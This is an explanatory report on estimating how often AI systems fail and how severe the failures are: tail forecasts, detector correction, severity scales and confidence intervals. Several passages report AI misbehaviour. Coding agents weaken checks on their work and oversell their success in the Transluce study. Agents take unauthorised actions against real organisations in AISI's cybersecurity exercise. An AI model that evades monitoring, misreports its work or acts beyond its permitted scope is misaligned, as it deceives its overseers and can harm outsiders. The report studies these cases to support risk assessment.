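Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table, so that a is about −5.68 and b about −19.52. The line then gives the other two:

| Share of queries | Chance of failure per reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
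| Riskiest 1 in 100 | at least 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | at least 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | at least 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | at least 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The tester would probably have seen no failures, but the forecast is that about one query among 100,000 will fail at least once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 50 means that a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low:

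| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |

An error of a factor of 50 is large, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the average error for the riskiest query was only a factor of about 1.5.

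The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight well beyond the test data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) checked it on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the highest-risk prompts was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

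Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. Suppose failure C happens only when two customers share both a name and a date of birth, which occurs in one retrieval in 50,000. A random sample of 3,000 retrievals would have a 94% chance of including no such cases, but the agent would handle about 20 of them a month. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary retrievals may provide no information about these cases.

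No forecaster can recover information that the test lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model to make its worst failures easier to predict. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60. A team that can't retrain its model would do better to search its logs for unusual kinds of input and test those separately.

Other recent work reduces the number of samples needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts. To avoid so many attempts, they sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They correct for the difference by weighting each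 harmful reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the less safe one. If 20% of the sampled replies are harmful and their average weight is 0.001, the estimate for the real model is 0.02%.

This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the real model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives another way to estimate such probabilities and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecast. Better estimates still require representative queries, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a query's probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

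### Rates in different populations

Even a rate from real use may not apply to other users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce, compares two sets of sessions in which AI agents wrote software. One set came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers, and the other from Transluce's staff. A language model judged whether each agent had evaded monitoring, meaning that it weakened a check on its work without the user's permission, and whether it had oversold its success. The model also marked which cases were severe.

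| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Monitor evasion, all | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Overselling, all | 34.7% | 5.7% |

The monitor-evasion figures cover 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and 3,671 of Transluce's own. With 3,671 sessions, a rate of 0.0% means at most one severe case, because two would round to 0.1%.

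The two groups probably gave their agents different tasks and rules, so the gap doesn't show that Transluce's agents were safer. Many coding sessions include no check that an agent could evade, so part of the gap may come from the choice of denominator. One SWE-chat user, whose sessions had explicit rules for code review, accounted for almost half the severe cases of monitor evasion. Without that user's cases, the rate would fall to about 1%. Transluce also warns against using these data to compare models, because people used different models for different work.

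A third company could use the study to decide what to look for, but it would have little reason to adopt 1.9%, 0.0% or their average. It could measure the rate in its own sessions, separately for those with and without a review step. If it knew how common each type was, it could combine the two rates in the same way as the rates for routine and difficult questions.

### From uses to users

A rate per use can make a failure look rarer than it is from a customer's point of view. If the failure has probability p on each use and uses are independent, the chance that someone experiences it at least once in n uses is

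1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that all n uses go well is (1 − p)^n. For failure A, p is 2%, so a customer who gets 10 answers has an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer, and a customer who gets 50 has a 64% chance.

The expected number of failures, n × p, is close to the chance of at least one failure only when n × p is small. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. They correctly expect an average of one harmful reply a day, but their formula also treats that average as the chance of at least one. If the queries are independent, that chance is about 63%.

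An AI system's errors are often not independent. Suppose an agent gets 20% of answers wrong for the 10% of customers who ask about a product with a confusing returns policy, and makes no errors for anyone else. The average error rate is still 2%. But over 10 answers each, 89% of the customers asking about that product get at least one wrong answer and the others get none, so 8.9% of all customers are affected, about half of what the formula gives. The expected number of wrong answers is the same in both cases, but they fall on fewer people.

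Without any assumption about independence, the share of customers who get at least one wrong answer out of 10 could be from 2% to 20%. It is 2% if the same customers get wrong answers every time, and 20% if no customer gets more than one.

If every session in the coding-agent data had an independent 1.9% chance of severe monitor evasion, a developer would have a 62% chance of at least one case in 50 sessions. But almost half the cases came from one user, so most developers probably face a much lower chance. A team with user identifiers in its logs should count affected users directly instead of using the formula.

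### From flagged cases to true cases

Logs are usually too long for people to read, so teams rely on a detector, such as a grader model or a keyword filter, to find failures. It will flag some good answers and miss some bad ones. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true failures, and recall is the share of true failures that the detector flags. The correction is

true cases = flagged cases × precision ÷ recall

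Multiplying the number of flagged answers by the grader's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds the failures it missed. Suppose a grader flags 300 of 10,000 answers as wrong, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. It has correctly flagged 300 × 0.60 = 180 failures, so there are 180 ÷ 0.75 = 240 failures in all. The frequency is 2.4%, lower than the 3% of answers flagged.

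Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because people can check a sample of the flagged answers. Recall is harder because it depends on failures that nobody has found, so the team also has to check a random sample of the 9,700 unflagged answers. If it checks 500 and finds three failures, it can estimate that the grader missed about 58, which gives a total of 238. Finding one failure would instead give a total of about 199, and finding six would give about 296. For a rare failure, even a large sample of unflagged answers may contain none.

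Precision also falls as failures become rarer, as in the earlier example of testing for a rare condition, so a figure from a test set may be badly wrong in use. In the example, the grader wrongly flags 120 of the 9,760 good answers, or 1.23%. Suppose it makes errors at the same rates on 10,000 real answers, of which only 24 are wrong. It will flag 18 of these and about 123 good answers, so its precision falls to 13%. Using the old precision of 60% would give an estimate of 113 failures, nearly five times too many. When only the error rates carry over, a different formula avoids the problem:

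true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that the detector flags. Here the formula gives a failure rate of (1.41% − 1.23%) ÷ (75% − 1.23%), or about 0.24%, which is correct. But when failures are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to small errors. If the false alarm rate were really 1.1% instead of 1.23%, the estimate would rise to about 0.42%.

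To avoid false positives among severe cases, Transluce had a second model argue against every severe label before deciding whether to keep it, and instructed the judge not to label a case severe without strong evidence in the transcript. This probably raised precision but lowered recall somewhat. If precision were 90% and recall 60%, the true rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat would be 1.9% × 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or about 2.9%. These precision and recall values are illustrative, and a team would have to measure both before using the corrected rate.

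The forecasts in OpenAI's deployment simulation need the same correction before they can be used as true frequencies. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, which makes the comparison fair but can hide errors the graders make both times. If a grader missed half of all invented tool results, the forecast and the later rate would still match, but both would be half the true figure.

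## Rating severity

Severity is a distribution, because the same kind of failure can cause almost no harm on one occasion and a great deal on another. A full description would give each possible amount of harm and the share of failures that cause it. The expected-loss formula requires only the mean harm per failure.

If an agent makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 999 cost $10 each and one costs $1,000,000, the mean cost is about $1,010. No single mistake cost close to that, and one caused 99% of the harm. An agent whose mistakes always cost $1,010 would have the same expected loss per mistake, but its team would have to reduce that loss by making mistakes less frequent overall, while the first team might remove nearly all of its loss by limiting large transactions.

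A random sample can also easily miss a tail like this. A sample of 100 of the mistakes has a 90% chance of leaving out the expensive one, in which case the sample mean is $10. If the sample includes it, the mean is $10,010, and neither figure is close to the true mean.

The $2 for each wrong policy answer in the example register is a mean, and a few answers could account for much of the harm. If 99,990 of the month's 100,000 wrong answers cost $1 each, the other ten could cost $10,001 each, perhaps because customers bought expensive goods that they couldn't return. The mean would still be $2, but ten answers would cause half the harm. The company could have staff answer questions about returning expensive goods, which would probably be cheaper than improving every answer.

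### What to record

Failure B, the deletion of customers' records, shows how it can help to summarise severity in more than one way. Suppose that in eight of the month's ten cases, staff can rebuild the records for $2,500 each. In the other two, the records are lost permanently, and each case causes $90,000 of harm.

| What to record | Value for failure B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $20,000 | No customer suffers a loss of this size |
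| High percentile, here the 90th | $90,000 | Ignores how bad the cases beyond it are |
| Worst credible case | $2 million, if the agent deletes a large business customer's whole account | Depends on what the assessor finds credible |
| Reversibility | Staff can reverse 8 cases in 10 | Changes with the backups and with how soon somebody notices |
| Who bears the harm | Customers, who did nothing wrong | Has no natural number |

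A high percentile is a useful addition to the mean, but it can miss the tail. In the example of 1,000 mistakes, even the 99th percentile is $10. The mean of the worst 1% is safer because it includes the $1,000,000 mistake along with nine $10 mistakes, which gives about $100,000.

A worst credible case helps when there are too few failures to estimate the tail of the severity distribution. The team can base it on what the agent has permission to do, so that the rating doesn't depend on how much harm people can imagine. For example, losing a whole account in one session isn't credible if the agent can delete only one record per session, but losing every account may be if the agent has full access to the database.

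Reversibility is important because it determines whether a quick response can still help. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) divides uses of AI agents into four tiers of risk. The top tier, for irreversible harm, includes healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems. The second, for significant but recoverable harm, includes code deployment and the management of financial accounts. The field is only a rough guide to reversibility, though. A hospital's agent may book the wrong room, which takes a minute to correct, while a coding agent may delete the only copy of a year's work.

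The last row of the table also matters for failure D. The company can budget for wrongly granted refunds, but if the agent overcharged customers by the same $200, some of them might miss a rent payment.

### Four levels and how to anchor them

Many teams can't put a dollar figure on every failure, so they sort failures into levels. One of the best-known scales comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), a later edition of the standard behind the fuel-leak example. It has four levels, and a hazard belongs at the most severe level where it could meet at least one criterion. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts these levels for AI agents that do audit work.

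| Level | Harm to people in MIL-STD-882E | Monetary loss in MIL-STD-882E | Version for audit agents | Response for audit agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | The whole process loses its integrity | Stop automated work and escalate |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | A materially wrong result or a missed significant finding | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the result |
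| 3. Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million | A degraded but usable result | Periodic sampling |
| 4. Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 | Minimal effect | Automatic handling, or none for now |

The military scale also has criteria for environmental damage, which separate irreversible from reversible harm. Assessors pair the severity level with a letter for probability, so a marginal hazard at the fourth probability level is coded 3D. They don't multiply the two, so readers can see both in the code.

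The standard applies to AI too. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, includes artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons among the sources of hazards that military programmes must assess. But a company can't copy the dollar values unchanged, because all four failures in the register cost less than $100,000 each and would be negligible on money alone. The boundaries are also a matter of policy, and the Department of Defense raised them in the 2012 edition. On the previous edition's suggested scale, catastrophic losses began above $1 million, so an accident that wrecked $5 million of equipment went from catastrophic to critical.

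A company therefore needs its own anchors, which are short descriptions of what belongs at each level. These might suit the customer-service agent:

| Level | Cost of one failure | Personal data | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 or more | A leak puts somebody in physical danger | Several customers lose records for good |
| 2 | $1,000 to $99,999 | A stranger sees an address, or health or payment details | One customer loses records for good |
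| 3 | $10 to $999 | A stranger sees only a name or an order history | Staff restore the records after more than a day |
| 4 | Under $10 | No stranger sees anything | Staff restore the records within a day |

As in the military standard, each failure gets the most serious level that any column assigns it. Wrong policy answers go in level 4 and wrongly granted refunds in level 3. Failure C costs $600, which would put it in level 3, but it moves to level 2 if the stranger sees an address.

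Good anchors describe outcomes that two people could check. "A stranger sees an address" is a better anchor than "a materially wrong result", which leaves each auditor to decide what is material. The team should also write down what counts as evidence. For example, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, counts a crash as "serious injury or worse" only if the police report has a code for an incapacitating or fatal injury. If the company can't get the police report in time, it marks the crash as unknown.

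Raters also need to know whether to rate the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred. An agent may delete a customer's records an hour after a backup, so nobody loses anything. That failure is level 4 by actual harm but perhaps level 2 by potential harm. Both ratings are useful, but a register that mixes them will be inconsistent.

Syed and colleagues rate severity by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and how easily someone could detect the failure before it did harm. The first two describe the harm. Autonomy and detectability affect how often a mistake turns into harm, so a team that has already included this in its frequency estimate would count it again in severity. Syed and colleagues call their ratings illustrative and not validated. They rate all twelve of their examples critical or high, so the ratings are of little use for setting priorities.

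### Disagreement between raters

Two people should rate some of the same failures without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading because most failures are usually mild. Suppose each rater labels five of 100 failures critical and the rest marginal, but only one failure is on both critical lists. They agree on that failure and on 91 marginal ones, or 92% of the total, but they agree on only one of the nine failures that at least one of them called critical.

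Cohen's kappa is a common way to allow for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters had assigned their labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of failures. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The team then has to find out why the raters disagreed. One may have known about a backup that the other hadn't heard of, in which case they need to share what they know. They may have read an anchor differently, in which case someone should rewrite it and add the disputed case as an example. Or they may agree about what happened but disagree about how much a leaked address matters. More precise wording can't resolve that, so whoever is responsible for the register has to decide. Averaging the ratings is a poor way to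 settle any of these disagreements, since a 1 and a 3 average to a 2, which neither rater chose.

Language models can rate far more failures than people can, but they have biases of their own. Boston and colleagues cite research in which model graders matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers and answers in certain positions. Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than judging how much harm an answer did.

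### Injury, privacy and rights in one unit

To calculate a single expected loss for each failure, a team has to measure injuries, leaked data and violated rights in the same unit as refunds. For deaths, a standard method in economics is to ask how much people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. The method suits small risks spread over many people, and the result isn't the amount for which anyone would agree to die. Poorer people may also offer less only because they have less money.

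Pricing a privacy failure is harder because the harm depends heavily on who sees the data. A leaked address may do little more than annoy most customers, but it could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner. Suppose the $600 for failure C is made up of $100 for ordinary harm and $500 for a 1 in 10,000 chance that a leak leads to a death, priced at $5 million. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, the severity is $5,100 and the expected loss is about $1.7 million a month. If it is 1 in 100,000, the severity is $150 and the expected loss is about $50,000 a month. Even at 333 leaks a month, the company would take two and a half years to reach 10,000 leaks, so it can't learn the chance from its own records within a reasonable time.

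Dollar losses are a poor measure of severity when a failure violates people's rights. If the agent refuses valid refunds more often to customers with foreign names, each of them may lose only $20, but that figure leaves out the harm of being discriminated against. Many people also believe that no amount of convenience for other customers would make up for the discrimination, and a dollar figure can't represent that belief.

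A team with limited time makes trade-offs between harms whether or not it writes them down, which is the case for putting prices on them. The military scale also equates different harms, though roughly, since it rates one death, a hundred deaths and a $10 million loss all as catastrophic. A reasonable compromise is to record each harm in its natural unit, such as dollars, injuries or people whose data leaked, and apply prices only when comparing failures. Anyone who disagrees with a price can then change it without rating everything again.

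### Sorting findings by severity alone

Boston and colleagues tested how far severity levels can reduce the number of findings that people have to read. They used an early-stage AI agent that checked company documents for unrecorded liabilities. They ran it on clean documents for 120 fictional companies and on a second set with one planted error for 100 of them, for a total of 220 runs. Automatic monitors watched the runs and produced 10,453 findings.

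| What the monitors found | Findings | Level | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields that didn't match the document, mostly because the agent treated every document as an invoice | 10,057 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Other unusual results within one run | 79 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Too much time spent on one stage | 74 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Incomplete extraction compared with other runs | 23 | Critical | People |
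| Fewer documents processed than expected | 220 | Critical | People |

People therefore had to look at only 243 findings, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of these came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden macOS files as documents and so expected 20 documents per run instead of 10. Only the other 23 came from the agent's own behaviour.

Boston and colleagues disclose this and point out that leaving out the simulator's fault would make the reduction 445-fold. A larger reduction isn't necessarily better, since a rule that sent nothing to people would reduce their work even more. The number of serious failures among the 10,210 findings that nobody had to read matters more, and this is again a question of recall.

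At least one severity level was probably too low. The agent reported no problems in any document, including those with planted errors. Two known defects caused this, one of which was that the agent treated every document as an invoice. The study defines a failure that misses significant findings as critical, yet all the findings about the invoice defect were rated marginal, because Boston and colleagues had set each monitor's level in advance. The monitors also behaved the same way whether or not the documents contained an error. Boston and colleagues argue that a team should fix such basic defects before trying to detect individual mistakes. That seems right, but the levels sent the most common sign of one of these defects to automatic tracking.

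The paper's design calls for rating severity, probability and exposure, but the experiment used only severity to decide where findings went. The stated reason is that a simulated test of one system couldn't supply the other two. The result therefore doesn't show how well the full method works. Four of the paper's five authors work for Reins AI, a company in this business, so an independent test on a system in real use would be particularly valuable.

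### Counts at each level

A team that sorts its failures by severity can report the number at each level instead of an average. OpenAI has done this for the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which a model reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. Across tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did), the system raised no alerts at the top level and about 1,000 moderate ones. Many of these came from deliberate testing.

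An average severity score would hide most of this information. Suppose there were 20 million trajectories, and that a moderate alert scored 2, a top-level alert 3 and everything else 0. With 1,000 moderate alerts and no top-level ones, the average would be 2,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.0001. With 400 moderate and 400 top-level alerts, the average would be the same, although OpenAI would have 400 emergencies to deal with. The counts still need careful interpretation, because an alert is not a confirmed failure and the monitor may have missed some severe cases. Counting alerts from deliberate tests and ordinary work separately would make the counts easier to interpret.

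Waymo publishes more complete data, including miles driven and a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table below gives crashes per million miles. Waymo shows its 95% intervals only as charts, so the intervals in the table come from applying its stated method, an exact Poisson interval, to the crash counts inferred from its figures.

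| Outcome | Waymo crashes, approximate | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |

The categories overlap, since a crash with a serious injury also counts as a crash with an injury. Waymo includes deaths with serious injuries because a system that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would otherwise look safe. It doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because, it says, its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

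The rate for serious injuries is based on three crashes, so it is much less certain than the rate for all injuries. The upper end of its interval is about 14 times the lower end, compared with about 1.3 times for all injuries. The upper end is still far below the human benchmark, which supports the comparison even though the rate is imprecise.

The table also shows how severe Waymo's crashes are when they happen. About 1.6% of its injury crashes involved a serious injury or a death, against about 5.7% in the human benchmark. The true gap is probably larger, because Waymo raised the human figure for all injuries to allow for unreported crashes but couldn't do the same for serious ones. However, Waymo's share is very rough because it is based on only three serious crashes.

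A count of all crashes would be a much weaker measure of safety. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo had to report, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour, which usually means dents and scratches. The injury categories are also limited, because each crash counts once, under its worst injury. A crash that seriously injures four people therefore counts the same as one that seriously injures one.

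These figures come from the company that makes the product, but outsiders can check them against the crash reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Outsiders can rarely check its competitors this way because, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), other operators publish few or no mileage figures and no national rule requires them to.

### An estimate for one severe failure

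Crash rates describe harm that has already happened. When a severe failure has happened only once, a team may have to estimate how often it would happen again. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, did this after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit them. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified this as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying still, and dragged the pedestrian forward.

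Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA that November, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 2 million miles a month would have one every 5 to 50 months on average. Fortune (2023) reported Cruise as saying that it had recalled the software despite this estimate and wanted to make such events even rarer.

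The estimate equals 0.01 to 0.1 events per million miles. Waymo's rate for all crashes with serious injuries or deaths is about 0.01, so this fault alone could have matched or exceeded it. The comparison is loose, because a risk of serious injury doesn't always lead to one, and the two fleets drove in different places and years. But it shows that "once every 10 million miles" can be frequent for a failure this severe.

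Besides the risk estimate, Cruise cited a recent decision by California's Department of Motor Vehicles and a wish to improve public trust as reasons to act. It had already stopped its driverless cars. A severe failure can harm a company far beyond the cost of the injury. IIHS writes that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence in automated vehicles.

The recall also shows how the severity of a failure mode depends on its definition. With the updated software, the car would have stayed still after the first impact. If the failure mode is "the car pulls over when it should stay still", the update reduces its frequency. If it is "the car hits a pedestrian", the update reduces its severity, because the car would still have hit the pedestrian but would not have dragged them.

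## Recording uncertainty

Cruise estimated that a dangerous collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The width of that range is the uncertainty in a frequency. Uncertainty always describes one of the other three inputs. For example, exposure might be 5% higher than the logged figure, or the harm from a leak might be ten times the figure in the register. Multiplying opportunities by failures per opportunity and by dollars per failure gives an amount in dollars. Multiplying that amount by "fairly sure" would be meaningless, so uncertainty can't be a fourth factor.

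### Discounts and penalties

A team that rates its confidence in each estimate may still want to include the rating in the score. Suppose the company rates its confidence from 0 to 1 and adds failure E, in which the agent writes dates in a format the customer isn't used to. Nobody has tested E, but the company guesses that it costs $1,000 a month. The last two columns show a discount and a penalty for low confidence.

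| Failure mode | Expected loss | Confidence | Loss × confidence | Loss + $500,000 × (1 − confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong policy answer | $200,000 | 0.9 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
| B. Records deleted by mistake | $200,000 | 0.7 | $140,000 | $350,000 |
| C. Another customer's data shown | $200,000 | 0.2 | $40,000 | $600,000 |
| D. Refund wrongly granted | $200,000 | 0.9 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
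| E. Unfamiliar date format | $1,000 | 0 | $0 | $501,000 |

The discount pushes C far below A, B and D. C would cost $40,000 if the agent leaked data once in about 15,000 retrievals, but no test result supports that rate. By applying the discount, the company assumes that leaks are rare when it doesn't know how often they happen. The confidence term in CART, the red-teaming system, also lowers the priority of doubtful findings.

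The penalty puts C first, which may be right, but it also puts the date format second. If the agent got the format wrong in all 5 million answers a month, and each mistake caused one cent's worth of annoyance, the loss would be $50,000, a tenth of the penalty. Many possible failures have never been studied, so a large penalty can fill the top of the list with them. A smaller one would distort the ranking less, but any fixed penalty ignores how much harm the failure could do.

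A range in dollars avoids both errors. The date format failure could cost from nothing to $50,000 a month, while C could plausibly cost from almost nothing to several hundred thousand dollars. The company knows little about either failure, but only C could be expensive.

### Four sources of uncertainty

An estimate of expected loss can be wrong because there were too few observations, the tests differed from real use, or people disagree about severity. A register can also omit failure modes that nobody has thought of. A 95% interval calculated from test results accounts only for the limited number of observations.

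That shortage is serious for C, because an agent that leaked data once in 5,000 retrievals would have a 55% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. More tests of the same kind would help to distinguish it from an agent that never leaked.

More tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty about B much less, because all 50 deletions happened in simulation. Suppose the company simulated 10 million sessions and found 5,000 deletions. The 95% interval for the monthly loss would narrow to between $194,000 and $206,000. But if real customers phrase their requests in ways that make the agent delete records three times as often, the true loss is $600,000. Touzet and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty about a model's behaviour to training, which fits the model's internal structure to data. Developers therefore have no complete blueprint from which to predict what the model will do.

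Disagreement about severity also affects C. Assessors could put the harm per leak at $150 or $5,100, depending on how likely they think a leak is to lead to a death. They might also agree on the chance of a death but disagree about how much a customer's privacy is worth. An interval for the leak rate doesn't reflect either disagreement, because the calculation treats the $600 as exact.

Failure modes missing from the register have no interval. Zanotti and colleagues point out that even a foreseeable misuse may have no meaningful probability. Once a model could write code, it was easy to predict that someone would trick it into writing malware, but it isn't clear how anyone could have put a probability on this before large-scale release.

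*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gaps that assessors know about from risks that nobody has foreseen, and recommends leaving an ample buffer for the unforeseen risks. It also describes a category in between, of risks that assessors miss because of blind spots in their methods and that often surface only in deployment. For example, a team that tests its agent only in English might miss mistakes in Spanish that its own staff could have predicted.

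### The rule of three and the register's intervals

A clean test result still puts a limit on the frequency, p. As with repeated uses, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

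p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For C, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate the agent would leak data 1,000 times a month, at a cost of $600,000. These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. If the leak rate were any higher than 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 tests without a leak would have been less than one in twenty.

The rule depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the company ran its 3,000 tests on the records of 100 customers, and whether a record leaks depends on the record and not on the wording of the question. The company then has only 100 independent tests, so the limit rises to 3%, or $18 million a month.

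Other methods give intervals for the failures that did occur in testing. For A and D, a Wilson interval contains every value of p that satisfies

|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error that the observed share would have if p were the true frequency. For B, the table uses an exact Poisson interval, the same method Waymo uses for its crash rates. The lower end, 37.1, is the average count at which 50 or more deletions would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, 65.9, is the average count at which 50 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

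| Failure mode | Test result | Method | 95% interval for frequency | 95% interval for monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong policy answer | 200 in 10,000 | Wilson | 1.74% to 2.29% | $174,000 to $229,000 |
| B. Records deleted by mistake | 50 in 100,000 | Exact Poisson | 0.037% to 0.066% | $148,000 to $264,000 |
| C. Another customer's data shown | 0 in 3,000 | Rule of three | 0% to 0.1% | $0 to $600,000 |
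| D. Refund wrongly granted | 200 in 1,000 | Wilson | 17.6% to 22.6% | $176,000 to $226,000 |

The "95%" means that if the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true frequency. The rule of three allows a 5% chance that the upper limit is too low, whereas the other intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Using 2.5% for C too would raise its upper limit to about $737,000.

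Of the three failures seen in testing, B has the widest interval relative to its estimated rate, even though it had the most tests. For rare failures, relative precision depends mainly on how many times the failure was seen. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of that count, which is about 14% for B (seen 50 times) and 7% for A (seen 200 times). D was also seen 200 times, in a tenth as many tests as A, so its relative interval is about as narrow as A's.

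The intervals for A, B and D overlap so much that the test results give no reason to rank one above another. C could cost anything from nothing to three times as much as any of them.

### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

A correctly calculated interval can still be a poor guide to ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times that July, using seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

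The observed rate is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. But AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination that the public doesn't get. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to finish within its intended scope.

The interval therefore applies, at best, to more runs of the same exercise under the same conditions. Another thousand runs would narrow it but wouldn't make it more relevant to ordinary use. If the customer-service company applied 8.2% to its 20,000 sessions a month, it would expect 1,640 sessions with unauthorised actions against outsiders, an absurd figure. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

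The overall rate also depends on how many runs each model had, and a different mix of models could easily have given 3% or 20%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it (21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the remaining five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs.

The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. If this doubled the variance, the interval for all 122 runs would widen to about 3.6–17.8%. Doubling is roughly in line with the extra variation in Waymo's disengagements.

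The incident is much better evidence that the behaviour can happen than of how often it happens. AISI had not expected anything so extensive or severe. One well-documented case is enough reason for other organisations that test agents to add a row for this behaviour, even if they leave the frequency column blank.

### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Safety engineers were arguing about how to record uncertainty long before AI agents existed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a set of triplets:

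R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it does. They prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a common nuisance, as it is for B and A in the register.

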